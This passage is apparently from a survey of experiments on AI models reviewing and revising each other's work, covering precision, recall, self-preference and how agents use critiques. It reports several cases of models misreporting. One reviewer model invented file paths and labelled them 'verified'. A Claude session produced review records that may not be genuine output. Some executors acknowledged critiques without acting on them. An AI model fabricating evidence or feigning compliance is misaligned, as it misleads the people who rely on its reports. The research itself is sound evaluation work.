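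The formula also doesn't account for severity. In the best row of the invented example, the review led to 40 repairs and 8 breakages. That is a net improvement only if the average breakage does less than five times as much harm as the average repair does good. If the agent corrected 40 misleading comments and broke eight payment functions, accuracy would still have risen by 3.2 points.

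## Experiments on finding errors

To measure how well a reviewer tells wrong work from right, an experimenter has to know in advance where the errors are. The experimenter can plant errors in finished work and count how many the reviewer finds, or collect work that models submitted as finished, grade it with hidden tests, and ask the reviewer which pieces are wrong. How well models appear to review depends heavily on which method is used.

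### CriticGPT and planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment of the first type, in which OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that it had trained to criticise code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code themselves, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example.

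CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted for a critique, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques were more likely to include them. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed or edited some of them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

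The study also used bugs that contractors had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. McAleese and colleagues point out that these are more natural than planted bugs but usually easier for people to spot, since a person had already spotted them. In every experiment below, how hard the errors are to find depends partly on how researchers came to know about them.

### Ten kinds of review on the same 30 pieces

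Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* uses planted errors to compare same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted 150 errors, five in each piece: a factual error, an internal contradiction, something that would cause trouble in real use, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a function that counts business days included Saturdays, and a talk about MCP credited the protocol to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

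Four of the ten conditions used Claude as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the user's original request. Each condition covered every piece three times, for 900 sessions in total. Song later excluded 44 sessions: 14 failed calls and one run of 30 self-reviews with doubtful records.

The main score is F1. Song calculated it for each session and then averaged the results, so the F1 figures here don't follow exactly from the averages beside them.

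| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
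| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | Work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The best cross-model condition scored 3.7 points higher than fresh-context review, where Claude saw only the work in a new session, but the difference is not statistically significant. Thirty pieces are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Of the nine other conditions, only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from fresh-context review.

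Using a different model did not by itself improve the review. Gemini Flash did no better than Claude did at reviewing Claude's own work in the same conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points higher than Flash when both saw the request, which suggests that the choice of outside model matters. But Song used only one model at each level of strength, so the gap could come from a difference other than strength. The gap also wouldn't remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

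Withholding the request raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for the Gemini models and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer with a list of requirements may check the work against the list and overlook other faults. That is a hypothesis, because Song didn't test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing.

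### The revised case for a fresh session

The four Claude conditions come from Song's earlier study, *Cross-Context Review*. Its first version reported that fresh-context review beat all three alternatives. But Song had tested only the first of three runs. Fresh-context review had an F1 of 37.2% in that run, and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

The revised version averages the runs and excludes the doubtful one. Fresh-context review still clearly beats a second review in the same conversation, but it no longer significantly beats a single review in the same conversation or a review in a new session that also sees the request. Including the doubtful run would make all three differences significant again, so the broader claim that fresh-context review beats all three alternatives depends on records that Song could not verify.

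The remaining result may partly reflect language, because Claude tended to review in English in new sessions and in Korean in the old conversation. The practical advice is still to ask for a second look in a new session if the model has already reviewed its work once.

Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session found errors the first had missed: seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A review can check numbers and logic thoroughly without checking the references.

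### Do two models find different errors?

Two reviewers can have similar F1 scores but find different errors. Jaccard overlap measures how much their findings agree by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. It is 100% if they found exactly the same errors and 0% if they had none in common. In the first run of *When Does a Second Model Help?*, fresh-context Claude reviews matched 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 reviews of the work alone matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors and at least one matched 85, so the overlap was 35/85, or 41%.

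A model doesn't find the same errors every time, so that figure needs a baseline. The errors found by two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude paired with an outside model. Asking the same model again therefore already provided a good deal of variety, and changing the model added some more.

Together, the two models' reviews matched 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews matched 42.7%. The difference is significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22 points. These were among the best runs for both arrangements, but even the lowest result from any mixed pair, 44.7%, was higher than the best from two Claude reviews.

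The mixed pair had a much smaller advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where no call had failed, it matched 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a gap that chance could easily explain. Asking GPT-5.4, the stronger reviewer, twice therefore gave most of the benefit.

The mixed pair also found fewer errors than independent reviewers would have, 85 instead of about 96. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87, and all three missed the remaining 63 errors.

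Song also reanalysed ReaLMistake, a public collection of mistakes in model responses, using detection results that others had published. Across 900 responses, adding a different model changed recall by half a point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Where mixing models did raise recall, it also raised false alarms. The models were from early 2024 and gave only one verdict per response, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

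Some evidence also comes from real code. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analysed 18 pieces of work that a software team had each sent to two to four models. Of the 154 confirmed issues in the team's records, 87 were each found by a single model. No model version found more than 64% of the issues in the work it reviewed.

The answer key came mostly from what the models had found, so it leaves out defects they all missed. A Claude model helped draft the key, and Claude models were also among the reviewers. Stone did not repeat reviews with the same model, so the 87 issues could reflect ordinary variation between sessions as well as differences between models.

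Stone's most quoted recommendation, to add a second provider, relies on a curve in which average coverage rises from 34% to 57%. The curve exaggerates the benefit because it counts issues against a provider even when they were in work that provider never saw. Kimi, for example, found 47 of the 100 issues in the work it reviewed, but the curve uses 47 of 154. The reliable finding is that a single review of real code missed at least a third of the defects that the team eventually confirmed.

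Stone also reports that Gemini 3.1 sometimes invented file paths and identifiers and presented them as "verified". The team observed this but did not measure how often it happened. It is a serious hazard for verbatim relay, because a primary agent that trusts the label would accept fabricated evidence unless it opened the file.

An informal test on the blog clementzach used two inexpensive models on short Python problems. The odds of detecting a bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. However, the post's overall recall of 12.1% is hard to reconcile with its regression, which implies a detection rate of about 30%. The test adds little to Song's evidence.

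### Code, documents and unfamiliar tools

Song's overall averages hide opposite results for code and tutorials. On code, fresh-context Claude had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code but raised more false alarms. On tutorials, fresh-context Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 with the request scored 42.1%, and all six cross-model conditions did better than all four Claude conditions.

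Song suggests that Claude understands the structure of its own code, while another model has different expectations about what makes a document complete and consistent. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and each category contains only ten pieces. The tutorial result is consistent across outside models, though, and language can't fully explain it, because Claude's self-reviews in Korean scored only 22.3% on tutorials.

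A smaller study of 12 news articles that PolitiFact had checked supports the same conclusion. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 77% of 43 known errors and fresh-context Claude found 56%. But at most 16% of any reviewer's findings matched a known error.

Cross-model review also produced a distinctive kind of false alarm. A keyword search attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms from outside models to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool associated with Claude did not exist. Most likely, the feature or tool was missing from the reviewer's training data, perhaps because it was too new. Song did not check the classification by hand.

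These cases were only about 7% of the false alarms, but they would be awkward in an agent loop. A primary agent could be using a tool successfully when the reviewer confidently says the tool is fictional. If the agent defers, it will remove something that works. Checking the tool's current documentation would settle the matter, but an instruction to consider another perspective might not prompt the agent to do so.

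Severity labels offer little help in deciding which findings to check. Outside reviewers marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they also marked 55% of their false alarms that way, so an agent that handled only findings with those labels would still receive most of the false alarms. Claude's labels were more informative, since it marked 55% of its correct findings and 28% of its false alarms as major or critical.

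### Weaknesses in the measurements

*When Does a Second Model Help?* is a single-author preprint. Its automated scoring can credit false findings and penalise correct reports of unplanted defects. A finding needs two points to count as correct, and naming the exact line of a planted error earns three. Under this system, the false overflow claim in the review of `sum_to` could have received credit for the off-by-one error just by citing the line with the loop. Song did not check a sample of the matches by hand.

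The scoring also compares keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-context Claude reviews were in English, while the other conditions produced mostly Korean reviews. This could have lowered Claude's score and made the outside models look better by comparison.

The records of the Claude reviews are a more serious concern. Another Claude session copied the reviews into files without keeping the original outputs. In the run that Song excluded, 92% of the finding descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not be real review output. Song found no such evidence against the other runs but couldn't verify them. The records for the outside models are better, although GPT-5.4 worked through a program that could read local files, and no record shows which folder it had access to. Its findings don't mention the answer key.

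For these reasons, the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern, which is that every reviewer missed most of the planted errors and repeated reviews found more.

### Accepting or rejecting finished changes

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested models on a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, building on the code left by its earlier work. Hidden tests based on the developers' own tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

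Agents regularly submitted faulty work after their own tests had passed. For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for 21,800 reviews in total.

For each review, the reviewer worked in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, with no information about who had written the code. It could write and run tests, using up to 60 model calls, 45 minutes of tool use and 90 minutes overall. It could accept the implementation, reject it or abstain.

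Youden's J summarises the results in one number. It is the share of wrong work that the reviewer rejects, plus the share of correct work that it accepts, minus 1. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0. If the reviewer always reaches a decision, J is the difference between r and f in the formula for the effect of a review on accuracy.

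| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
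| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Seven models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its rejections gave almost no information about which code was wrong. Counting only the wrong code it rejected would make it look like a demanding reviewer.

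Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected the wrong version of the code and accepted the correct one in 19% of matched pairs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 9%. The figures imply that Astra gave both versions the same verdict more than four times out of five, so its decision depended more on the request than on whether the code worked.

Even when reviewers could run code, their tests rarely exposed the error. Between 94% and 98% of reviews included tests that ran and exercised the code, but across the ten reviewers, the wrong version failed those tests and the correct version passed them in only 2% to 13% of pairs. A test of `sum_to(3)` exposes the off-by-one error only if the reviewer thinks to try it and knows that the answer should be 6. In a larger project, the difficult part is often working out which behaviour to test.

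Half of the items in the experiment were wrong, a larger share than many teams would see. If 80% of an agent's 1,000 changes were correct, Opus 5.5 would reject about 46 of the 200 wrong ones and 62 of the 800 correct ones, so fewer than half of its rejections would be justified. An acceptance would be even less informative, raising the chance that a change is correct from 80% to about 83%.

The hidden tests are not a perfect standard. Models wrote the request specifications from the developers' tests, and other models checked them, but people have not yet reviewed them all. Two models failed to solve about one in five of the specifications in up to 16 attempts. If a specification omitted something that the tests required, a reviewer could reasonably accept code that fails them. Code that passes the tests can also have faults they don't cover, so some rejections of "correct" work may be justified.

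A related experiment suggests that such ambiguity is common. Four models wrote tests from the specifications alone, and the developers' correct implementation passed only 30% to 56% of their test suites. Either the models misread the specifications or the specifications allowed more than one reading. Cuadron and Gupta thus show that these models couldn't predict hidden test results from the information they had. A reviewer who could consult the user or had better requirements might do better. Cuadron and Gupta's separate repair experiments also indicate that an outside failure message helps agents.

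### Leniency towards familiar work

Reviewers in the BOBA experiment were not told which model had written the code, but some still accepted their own work more often than other models' work. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong ones. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct ones. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those by other models.

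*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this pattern self-preference, where a model favours its own output over text by other models or people. It distinguishes this from self-recognition, the ability to identify that output. A model can prefer its own output without recognising it, so hiding the author's name does not guarantee neutral judgement.

Self-preference can be justified, because a strong model's own answer may be better. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), this is true of much of the self-preference in capable models. Harmful self-preference, where the evaluator prefers its own answer even though it is worse, persists mainly on tasks the evaluator itself gets wrong. Stronger models make such errors less often but favor their own answers more strongly when they do. Having the evaluator reason at length before judging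 reduces this harmful bias.

The GPT reviewers mainly became stricter when they reviewed another model's code instead of their own, rejecting more of the wrong implementations and more of the correct ones. Switching from self-review to cross-model review could therefore produce many more objections and look more rigorous, even if the reviewers were no better at telling faulty code from correct code.

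Shared mistakes can make an outside reviewer too accepting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

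The study then used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated weaker models, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct, and underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong where the key was wrong. A reviewer that solves a task itself and compares the results could make the same mistakes, including raising false alarms about work better than its own. The comparison is limited because the graders in the study never read another model's reasoning, so they had no chance to revise their answers.

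### Why the two main studies sound so different

Song's results support using an additional reviewer, while Cuadron and Gupta conclude that their reviewers barely beat chance. Model strength can't explain the difference, because the BOBA reviewers are newer and mostly more capable. The reviewers in the two studies were given different tasks and different errors.

In Song's experiment, a reviewer got credit for each planted error it found. All 30 pieces had five planted errors each, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a reviewer would reject correct work. A reviewer that rejected every piece would have been right every time. In the BOBA experiment, rejecting every piece would have been wrong half the time, and a reviewer got no credit for noticing a real but irrelevant flaw.

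In BOBA, the authoring agent had also usually tested its code and found nothing wrong, so the easiest mistakes were probably gone before the review. Planted errors don't go through that process. Some contradict another sentence in the same document, so a careful reader can find them without knowing anything about the rest of a project.

The results agree better when the errors are similar. For nine of the ten models in BOBA, the most common fault was breaking behaviour that the request had not mentioned. Another fault was omitting part of the specification. Song's reviewers were also poor at finding omissions. Fresh-context Claude found 19% of omissions and 48% of factual errors, while GPT-5.4 with the request found 21% and 58%.

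A list of findings is more useful to a primary agent than a bare rejection, because the agent can test each finding and discard the false ones instead of guessing what is wrong. This advantage disappears if the agent treats any finding as a reason to change the work. Fresh-context reviews in Song's experiment contained about three unmatched findings per piece, so an agent following that rule would send back almost everything, much like the strict reviewers in BOBA.

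## Experiments on revising work after a review

Experiments that include the revision step also measure how the primary agent uses the review, so they can provide values for the repair rate s and the breakage rate d.

This research started from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang, Chen and colleagues studied intrinsic self-correction, where a model tries to improve its answer without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, models struggled to correct themselves this way, and their accuracy sometimes fell. The GPT-4 scores that Reitich reanalysed come from this paper.

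Models have changed a great deal since then, but the finding left open which kinds of outside feedback make revision worthwhile. A second model's review is outside feedback, but it may contain no information that the agent didn't already have.

### Three reviewers for the same 100 answers

Tanveer kept the drafts fixed and changed only the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed these solutions: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key, and had to accept or reject the solution and write a critique. If the reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the solution with the critique and revised it once. A program scored each result by comparing the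 final number with the reference answer.

Because Tanveer recorded the outcome of every rejection, the results supply every term in the accuracy formula, with p at 0.52:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (r) | Correct answers rejected (f) | Repaired after rejection (s) | Broken after rejection (d) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 58% |
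| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 of 27 | 0 of 1 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 of 2 | no cases | 52% |

For the first two reviewers, the formula gives:

```text
Flash-Lite:   0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22  −  0.52 × 0.35 × 0.17  =  0.09 − 0.03  =  +0.06
gpt-oss-20b:  0.48 × 0.56 × 0.44  −  0.52 × 0.02 × 0     =  0.12 − 0     =  +0.12
```

Flash-Lite caught far more of its own errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but its reviews led to a gain of 6 points, compared with 12 from gpt-oss-20b's. Only 69% of Flash-Lite's rejections were of wrong answers, compared with 96% of gpt-oss-20b's. Flash-Lite also left its answer unchanged after 24 of its own 59 rejections, but after only 4 of the 28 from gpt-oss-20b. The 12-point gain is statistically significant, but the 6-point gain and the difference between the two gains are not.

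Flash-Lite's reviews of its own work rejected 18 correct answers, but it usually kept those answers and spoiled only three. If it had spoiled all 18, it would have finished with 43 correct answers, nine fewer than without any review. Counting only the three spoiled answers therefore makes the reviewer look safer than it was.

Tanveer credits the reviewer's capability in the title, but gpt-oss-20b also comes from a different model family. Tanveer also gives no score for gpt-oss-20b working alone. If it can solve more than 64 of the problems, a user would do better to give it the whole task. A rate limit left 16% of its reviews empty, and these counted as acceptances. As Tanveer points out, this can only have lowered its recall, but it could also have hidden some false alarms.

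An answer took 668 tokens on average without review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with the better review from gpt-oss-20b. Llama's reviews doubled token use without changing any answers.

### How a false critique turned 17 into 7

One of the three broken answers followed a persuasive but wrong review. Flash-Lite had correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles through points in a triangle. The reviewer rejected the answer because the solution assumed that 17 sets of three points "will always form 17 distinct circles". It cited the nine-point circle, a well-known theorem, to argue that the true number must be smaller. Flash-Lite accepted this and changed its answer to 7.

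The numbers fit a problem about six points, the corners of a triangle and the midpoints of its sides. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six, but three of those choices lie along a side and so don't define a circle, which leaves 17. The critique is right that two sets of three points can share a circle, which happens when four of the points lie on one. The nine-point circle does exist, and it passes through the three midpoints and six other special points of the triangle. But in an ordinary triangle, with no right angle and no two sides equal, none of those six other points is a corner, so the nine-point circle is one of the 17 and doesn't reduce the count.

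The critique therefore combines a sound general warning and a real theorem with a conclusion that doesn't follow. If a server relayed it verbatim, the primary agent would receive a fluent paragraph with no sign of a mistake. But an agent could easily test the claim by picking coordinates for a triangle, computing the circle through each set of three points, and counting the distinct circles.

Other reviews failed in other ways. Flash-Lite stated a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard without justifying it, and the formula gives 42, while the reference answer is 38. Llama confidently restated a solution's reasoning and approved its answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. Tanveer chose these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how common each failure is. The experiment also doesn't show that confident wording caused Flash-Lite to change 17 to 7, because Flash-Lite never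 received the same objection in more tentative words.

### When a correct review changes nothing

An agent can also ignore a correct review. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for models to review each other's work on 4,181 olympiad problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played every role, so the study concerns how a review reaches the agent, not the benefit of using a different model.

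The first arrangement is a pipeline in which a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes a candidate answer, and a reviewer either submits the answer or sends it back with a critique. The critique arrives as separate advice, so the executor can acknowledge it without changing the answer.

The second, called broadcast, puts three copies of the model in a shared discussion. The copies' reported confidence determines who speaks next. Once there is a candidate answer, each copy can approve, reject or revise it, and the group can submit only an answer that all three approve.

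After a submission, an evaluator compared the answer with the reference answer and allowed retries if it was wrong. Yang and colleagues also tested the model with a single attempt, and a single agent that could retry but had no reviewer.

| Arrangement | Correct at first submission | Correct in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
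| Pipeline with reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Broadcast | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The pipeline's reviewer had a precision of 0.861, compared with 0.644 for objections in the broadcast discussion. But when an objection was useful, the pipeline changed its answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% for broadcast. A useful objection led to a correct answer 5.1% of the time in the pipeline and 28.6% in broadcast. In one example, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

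The low uptake that Yang and colleagues emphasise accounts for only part of the gap between the pipeline and broadcast. After a useful objection, agents in broadcast changed their answer 2.8 times as often as those in the pipeline and corrected it 5.6 times as often, so their changes were about twice as likely to be right (31% compared with 15%). The rules also explain some of the difference in uptake, since a single objector can block a submission in broadcast, while the executor in the pipeline can proceed despite an objection.

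The pipeline's resistance to criticism had an advantage. When a reviewer objected to a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and broadcast kept it 71% of the time. Yang and colleagues' figures don't fill in every term of the formula, but precision can replace the missing ones if the calculation starts from 1,000 objections instead of 1,000 drafts:

| | Real errors among 1,000 objections | Repaired | False alarms | Correct answers broken | Net gain |
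|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 861 | 44 | 139 | 11 | 33 |
| Broadcast | 644 | 184 | 356 | 103 | 81 |

These are rough estimates because the published rates may not all cover the same cases. They suggest that broadcast gained more from its objections but also made about nine times as many correct answers wrong. Revising readily helped it because most objections were right and a fair share of the changes succeeded.

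Yang and colleagues then tried to make the pipeline's executor attend more closely to the critique. One version required the executor to acknowledge the critique explicitly. Another put the critique directly in the executor's working context instead of in a separate advice field.

| Pipeline version | Answer changed after a useful objection | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 85.2% |
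| Forced acknowledgement | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Critique in the working context | 22.7% | 86.3% |

Requiring the executor to acknowledge the critique backfired, because it could comply by writing that it had considered the critique, without changing anything. An agent's statement that it has read a review is therefore poor evidence that it has used the review.

The version with the critique in the working context did better than forced acknowledgement on both uptake and accuracy, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that presenting the critique directly helps. But it had lower uptake than the original pipeline and higher accuracy, so uptake can't explain that improvement. Giving the original pipeline more rounds of internal review also raised accuracy to 86.3%, though the share of false alarms that did harm rose from 8% to 18%.

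Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in a smaller test, with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 problems, and the results give another reason not to treat uptake as a goal. Broadcast again acted on far more of the useful objections, 74% compared with 9%, but this time it finished with 58.7% of problems correct, behind both the pipeline (65.6%) and the single agent with retries (60.5%).

These results count against the simplest version of the deference hypothesis, that an agent will accept whatever a reviewer reports. The pipeline's executor mostly kept its answers, whether the critique was right or wrong. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the executor failed to take in the critique or gave it less weight than its own reasoning. With a review tool, as in their pipeline, the primary agent alone decides what to change, but a tool result enters the agent's context directly.

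### What two words from a test can do

Cuadron and Gupta ran repair experiments without a written review. When an agent's code failed the benchmark's hidden tests, the agent received only a message that verification had failed, with no reason. It then had one chance to repair the code before the next request in the chain.

A chain counts as complete if the project passes all the hidden tests after the last request. The bare message raised average completion across ten models from 51% to 59%. Gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 points, and for three of the ten, chance could explain the gain. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it was no more likely to fail the next request than if it had never made the mistake. Restarting on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information in the message, not just from the extra attempt.

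The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and added 47 to 294 model calls to each chain.

It is less clear how many failed requests agents can repair after one bare message. Cuadron and Gupta put it at a tenth to a third in their introduction and at a third to a half in their discussion. The ranges may describe different set-ups, since some of the repair runs kept a whole chain of requests in one conversation, while the benchmark normally starts a new conversation for each request. They also measured the share of newly failing tests that agents had fixed by the next request. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 60% with the message and 30% without it, while Kimi K3 fixed 28% with it and 8% without.

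Repeating the message that the code was wrong helped less and less. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of failed requests after one message and 54% to 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. A single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three that didn't name them. An agent that believes its code is correct learns little from being told again that it is wrong, but it can use the name of a failing test to decide where to look.

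The experimenters also rejected correct work at random, with a probability between 10% and 50%, in 100 chains by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. After about 98% of these false rejections, the code still passed its tests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the true messages, but completion never fell below the level without any messages.

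### From a bare message to a written review

These messages came from tests, so they were right unless the experimenters had deliberately made them wrong. A reviewer model would make many more mistakes. The formula gives an idea of the effect if the repair rate stays at 30% and the reviewers reject work as often as they did in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment. The table assumes 1,000 changes, of which 800 are correct:

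| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Repaired | Broken if d is 2% | Broken if d is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 62 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 467 | 36 | 9 | 47 |

With a breakage rate of 2%, as in the false-alarm experiment, even Astra's almost random rejections would produce a net gain of 27 correct changes, compared with 13 for Opus 5.5. However, Astra's rejections would require 586 repair rounds, compared with 108 for Opus 5.5. With a breakage rate of 10%, Astra's reviews would do more harm than good, while those of Opus 5.5 would still help.

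The breakage rate for a written review is probably higher than 2%. An agent that rechecks its work after a bare message and finds nothing wrong has no particular change to make. A false finding in a written review suggests one, such as making `sum_to` reject every n above 65535. In the two mathematics experiments, agents received written critiques and broke between 8% and 29% of the correct answers that a reviewer had objected to. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the written critiques caused the extra breakage. No experiment here sent the same agent both a bare false alarm and a written one.

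### Training a critic to judge before it advises

Most review tools use a general-purpose model as the reviewer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model specifically to review. They used small Qwen2.5 models as an actor that solves mathematics problems and a critic that reviews the solutions. Both started from the same base model. The actor had been trained to revise its answers as the critique suggests, so it was more compliant than the executor in Yang and colleagues' pipeline.

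Xi and colleagues trained the critic by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The obvious method is to reward the critic when the actor's revised answer is correct. They tried three versions of this, and none produced a good critic. Two made the critic too cautious, so the actor kept its correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. The third, which gave extra reward for fixing wrong answers, made the critic too aggressive, and the actor changed more correct answers to wrong ones. Each version made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

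Their solution was to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. In the second, it also earned one when the actor's revision was correct, while the training kept it from losing the judgement it had acquired. The 7-billion-parameter models scored as follows, with a critic that had only learned to imitate example critiques for comparison:

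| Test set | Actor alone | With imitation-trained critic | With two-stage critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

On MATH, the two-stage critic judged 85% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for the imitation-trained one. On AQuA, the actor did worse with the weaker critic than it did alone.

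Xi and colleagues also made comparisons that many studies of review omit. Reinforcement learning on the actor, with no critic, brought it to 49.8% on MATH. A majority vote among 12 of that actor's answers reached 56.8%, while one answer, one critique and one revision reached 58.4%. SCoRe, a method that trains a single model to correct itself, scored 56.5%. A separate critic therefore did better than extra sampling with fewer generations, but only slightly better than a model trained for self-correction.

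The gains were smaller for stronger actors. On 500 MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised the score of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 79.1% to 80.3% and that of a reasoning model from 84.6% to 86.6%.

On TheoremQA, a set of problems from mathematics, science and finance, the same reasoning model scored 21.6% alone and 29.8% with the imitation-trained critic. Yet that critic judged only 24% of the answers correctly and must have approved most of the wrong ones. The two-stage critic judged 51% correctly but raised the score only to 30.4%. In this set-up the actor writes a second version after every critique, even a favourable one, so most of the 8-point gain probably came from the second attempt and not from the critic's judgement.

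### A critic that inspects the environment

A critic can also become more useful by gathering information. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, gave a critic access to a working copy of the agent's environment, restored to its state at a chosen step. The agents carried out tasks in simulated phone apps (AppWorld), a text-based household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The critic was instructed to stop pursuing the task, check the agent's work against the copy and change nothing. It then wrote a critique with a verdict and, if it had found a problem, a corrected next step.

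The critic ran on the same model as the agent, so any benefit came from the inspection, the fresh instructions or the extra computation. Li and colleagues compared the critic with three other kinds of help: the agent's own reflection, a next action written by a stronger model, and advice based on a note about common failures in earlier tasks. They applied each kind at every step but the last of 1,864 recorded runs and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 alternative outcomes.

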